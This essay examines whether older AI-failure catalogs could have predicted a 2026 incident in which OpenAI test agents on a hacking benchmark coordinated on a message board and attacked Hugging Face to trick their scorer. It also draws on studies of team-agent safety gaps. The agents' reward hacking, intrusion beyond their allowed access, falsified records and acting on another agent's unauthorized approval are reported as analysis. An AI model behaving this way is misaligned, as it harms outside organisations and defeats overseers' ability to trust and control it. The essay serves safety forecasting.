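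OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. To measure the models' full capabilities, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately, but many began exchanging messages, and several hundred went on to attack Hugging Face.

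Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. It could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. On 20 July, a day after a security alert, OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

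On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) also reported that the agents intended to steal the answers.

An outside investigation in August revised this account. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of what the agents had done and written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct flags, days before they attacked Hugging Face. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained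 the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting their cheating.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version the company was using never checked how an agent got its flag, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The investigation mostly covered a single week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Motives such as "wanting to learn how the scorer worked" come from the agents' written reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues would caution against reading too much into such words. Still, the revision matters for preventing a repeat. Keeping the answers somewhere safer might have been enough if the agents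 had only wanted the answers, but these agents already had them.

### What the older lists contained

OpenAI's August report fairly compares the incident to its own 2016 boat race. The boat circled for points and the agent attacked a company to satisfy a scorer, so both pursued a score instead of the task the score was meant to measure. Anyone who knew Krakovna's list had reason to expect general agents to do this too.

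The report names four patterns of behavior that contributed to the incident, and the older lists cover them unevenly.

| Pattern | Precedent among narrow systems |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Plenty, including the boat and the flipped block |
| Persisting with tasks that seem impossible | Weak. The boat never stopped circling, but it was collecting points |
| Communicating without permission | None in the 2016 timeline |
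| Adopting goals from other agents | None in the 2016 timeline |

Even the match with reward hacking is imperfect. The boat outscored human players, whereas the agents gained nothing from the attack. Many had already satisfied the literal objective when they produced their flags, and what they did afterwards was aimed at satisfying a rule that OpenAI's scorer didn't apply. The boat responded to points it actually received, but an agent that reads about its scorer can also respond to points it wrongly expects to receive.

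The lists did not indicate when such an incident would happen or that the victim would be an outside company. They were also a poor guide to its scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 30,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of breaking into another company's systems, we would expect three intrusions, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. But multiplying one agent's failure rate by the number of agents would not have predicted what happened, because these agents influenced each other. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, over 90 percent quickly took part.

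A more useful forecast would have said when to expect trouble. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

A developer could act on that by removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents for giving up on them. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken. The general claim that systems exploit their rewards is true, but it would not have led anyone to those 198 tasks.

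### Ability and inclination

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, argues that the details of the hack would have been hard to predict but that the ability to carry it out was no surprise. Several benchmarks had already shown that frontier models could find unknown security flaws and use them to break into realistic systems. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulation of a corporate network, a task that AISI estimated would take human experts several working days.

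Ability is only part of what a forecaster needs. For an agent that has the opportunity,

P(attack) = P(able) × P(tries, if able).

Hacking tests are evidence about a system's ability to attack, while lists of specification gaming are evidence about its inclination to misbehave, though they show little more than that some inclination exists. OpenAI's boat-racing agent could not have broken into a company whatever its inclinations, so the absence of such attacks by narrow systems was no evidence of what a capable system would try.

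METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested, which was better evidence about models' inclinations than the boat was. But only about 5 percent of the activity came from that model, according to the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026; the full report has the same title). Most of it came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no public test could have warned people about that particular model.

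Epoch AI also cited a near miss at AISI, in which a misconfigured test gave a model an impossible task. AISI reports that the model tried to reach the test infrastructure through an online service outside AISI's systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. This was a much closer precedent than the boat race because it involved a language model, a hacking test, a task with no solution and an attack on something other than the assigned target. Only one model was involved, so the incident gave no warning that models might cooperate.

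The closest warnings came from inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this. OpenAI now says these signs should have led to an earlier response. No public catalog could have included them because the company had not published them.

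Epoch AI already knew the outcome when it wrote, but the tests it cites came before it, and other developers have since reported similar events. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. On 28 July, security monitoring at AISI also detected data leaving one of its testing systems. There, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters. These reports make it less likely that something specific to OpenAI caused July's attack, though companies were also looking harder for such events by then.

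### Yampolskiy's forecasts

Yampolskiy expected AI failures to become more frequent and more severe. The forecasts had no numbers attached, so we can score only their direction.

| Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Failures will become more frequent | Recorded incidents rose from under 100 a year before 2022 to 362 in 2025. Failures per use fell for driverless cars and probably for some chatbots |
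| Failures will become more severe | Unclear. No catalog measures harm on a scale that allows a comparison over the whole period |
| General systems will have all the failures of narrow ones | False for today's agents, which have outgrown some early mistakes |
| General systems will also fail in new ways | Correct |
| One failure of a superintelligent system may be unrecoverable | Untested |

He was right that the number of recorded failures would rise, but growing use made that a safe prediction. The forecast would have been more informative if he had predicted that failures would rise faster than use. Trout and colleagues' indexes suggest that failures have risen more slowly than use, though they caution that failures may be underreported.

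Severity is harder to score because the worst case on record tends to get worse as cases accumulate. In both of the invented loss distributions, half of all losses exceed $2,000. With the heavy tail, the typical largest loss is about $143,000 after 99 failures and $286,000 after 198. With the thin tail, it rises only from about $14,000 to $16,000. The record grows in both cases even though individual failures are no more dangerous than before. To show that failures are becoming more severe, we would need to compare typical losses, or the same number of failures from each period.

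July's attack supports Yampolskiy's narrower claim that the damage from a failure is proportional to what the system can do. Although the attack injured nobody, it fits that claim better than his timeline does.

### What the Agent Incident Registry shows

The registry cannot supply a wider test as it stands, because its coding scheme has no field for whether a failure resembles an older one. Any count of such resemblances would also depend on how broadly the failures are described. Nearly every record resembles an older failure if the description is "an AI did something its users did not want", but hardly any does if the description includes the tools the agent used.

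The registry has 44 records for physical machines that do not use generative AI. These clearly belong to older types, and 43 of them involve realized harm. The other records are more relevant to general agents. In 336 of them, a generative system itself took the action, and Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 81 of these, or 24 percent.

They warn strongly against reading that percentage as a failure rate, because the registry samples what people disclose rather than what agents do. One independent research site supplied the largest block of records. The share with realized harm also depends on which sources are included, rising from 24 to 40 percent when records from the ten largest are removed.

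The figures for autonomy show how easily someone could draw the wrong conclusion.

| How the agent worked | Records | With realized harm | Vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| With a person approving actions | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Partly autonomously | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomously | 59 | 54% | 44% |

The apparent increase in realized harm with autonomy may come from how cases were disclosed. Researchers usually disclose a vulnerability before it hurts anyone, and such reports make up most of the records about assistants. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the four figures became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, with no steady rise. Some categories have very few cases, so these figures don't show that autonomy is harmless either.

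The registry's most useful finding is that tests can leave out failures that involve no attacker. In all 1,054 test cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark for agent security, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, including destructive commands and things published without anyone asking. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for these. This is a point in favor of catalogs, because hacking benchmarks may show what an agent can do but omit the circumstances in which it goes wrong by itself.

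### What narrow systems could not show

Unlike an image classifier, a general agent may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose an agent misbehaves on one task in 100, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see one failure in 1,000 tasks, and running more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in that incorrect rate.

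In the July incident, the agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, but they behaved worse in the test than they probably would have in a product, so this was not a case of agents behaving well because someone was watching. OpenAI later repeated such tests with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The agents may have been responding to different instructions, without trying to hide anything. Either way, results from one setting can badly mispredict behavior in another.

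The incident is better evidence of deliberate deception. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in falsifying records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the deception was aimed at the automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that a typical example among the worst cases was a malicious software change with a misleading description.

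Narrow systems have produced something similar by accident. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, so the human judge thought it had succeeded. The robot had learned a movement that earned approval. Unlike the July agents, which reasoned about their scorer, it had not reasoned about what the judge would check, and it could not have applied the trick to a different task.

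Image classifiers and boat-racing programs were incapable of strategic deception, so a catalog of their failures would contain no cases of it whether or not general agents are prone to it. The absence of such cases was therefore no evidence that general agents would be safe.

### Failures of groups

The flash crash of 2010 is probably the closest precedent on Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline for failures in groups of agents, because it involved trading programs reacting to one another. But trading programs don't divide up a project or leave a problem for another program to handle. Two studies from 2026 examine what happens when language models do these things.

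Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. In one task they had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so if t of the 100 test patients received treatment, the average cost was

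$500 + $35t.

The budget allowed 14 treatments, but 28 patients had sepsis, so software that kept to the budget would miss at least half of them. The agents had to choose between safety and staying within budget, and the researchers measured how much teams' choices differed from a single agent's.

A second task was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation. The table gives the difference between the team's safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points.

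| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on news recommendations and the largest on the other task. Someone who had tested it only on news recommendations would have expected its teams to be nearly as safe as a single agent.

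Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, and more likely to ignore or explain away dangers they noticed. Across the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Among runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points, so these three behaviors account for 84 percent of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the language model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome. For news recommendations, the same explanation worked consistently for only one model.

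Peer review and group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

In those teams, everyone had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people who share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios, and compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with the agents able to communicate:

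| What people shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for merging software changes | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts arriving piecemeal | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

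In the fourth setting, a shared order or booking, a single agent honored one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. The message containing the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's previously failed attempts honored the request, compared with 46 percent when they reran the attempts without the block.

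Adding agents or communication did not always help. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

July's agents failed in nearly the opposite way. Many abandoned their own tasks and took on the group's goals, rather than doing too little for the group. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognized its next step would be unauthorized. It continued after another agent posted an approval it had no right to give. Other agents called the activity unethical and refused to join. Testing agents one at a time would not show this influence, good or bad.

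### Hindsight

After an incident, it is easy to find an old example that resembles it. Suppose a list has 60 failures, and each has a 5 percent chance of loosely resembling whatever happens next. The chance that at least one will match is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

A match found this way is hardly evidence that the list could predict anything. The forecaster has to say in advance which entry matters.

The 2016 timeline was little help with that choice. Two of its sixteen entries resemble the July incident: the discovery program that learned to cheat in 1982 and, more loosely, the game AI that exploited a bug to build superweapons. A reader in 2016 had as much reason to expect general agents to see phantom objects in noise or call their users "Ambulance" as to expect them to cheat. Those other failures didn't foreshadow any notable later ones, and people who retell the boat race as a prophecy seldom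 mention them.

Fortune reported that safety researchers had been warning about such an incident for years. Many of them had reasons beyond the catalogs, such as the argument that capable agents will seek access and resources whatever their goal. That argument fits some of what happened in July, when agents began collecting credentials that might be useful to the group. It deserves some credit, but it included no prediction of when this behavior would appear, in which systems, or how often.

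By the summer of 2026, someone who combined METR's results on cheating with the hacking tests could have predicted more specifically that models of this kind, given unsolvable tasks and reduced safeguards, would attack systems outside the task. Developers could have disproved this forecast by running tests under these conditions without incident. But it would not have covered 700 agents attacking together.
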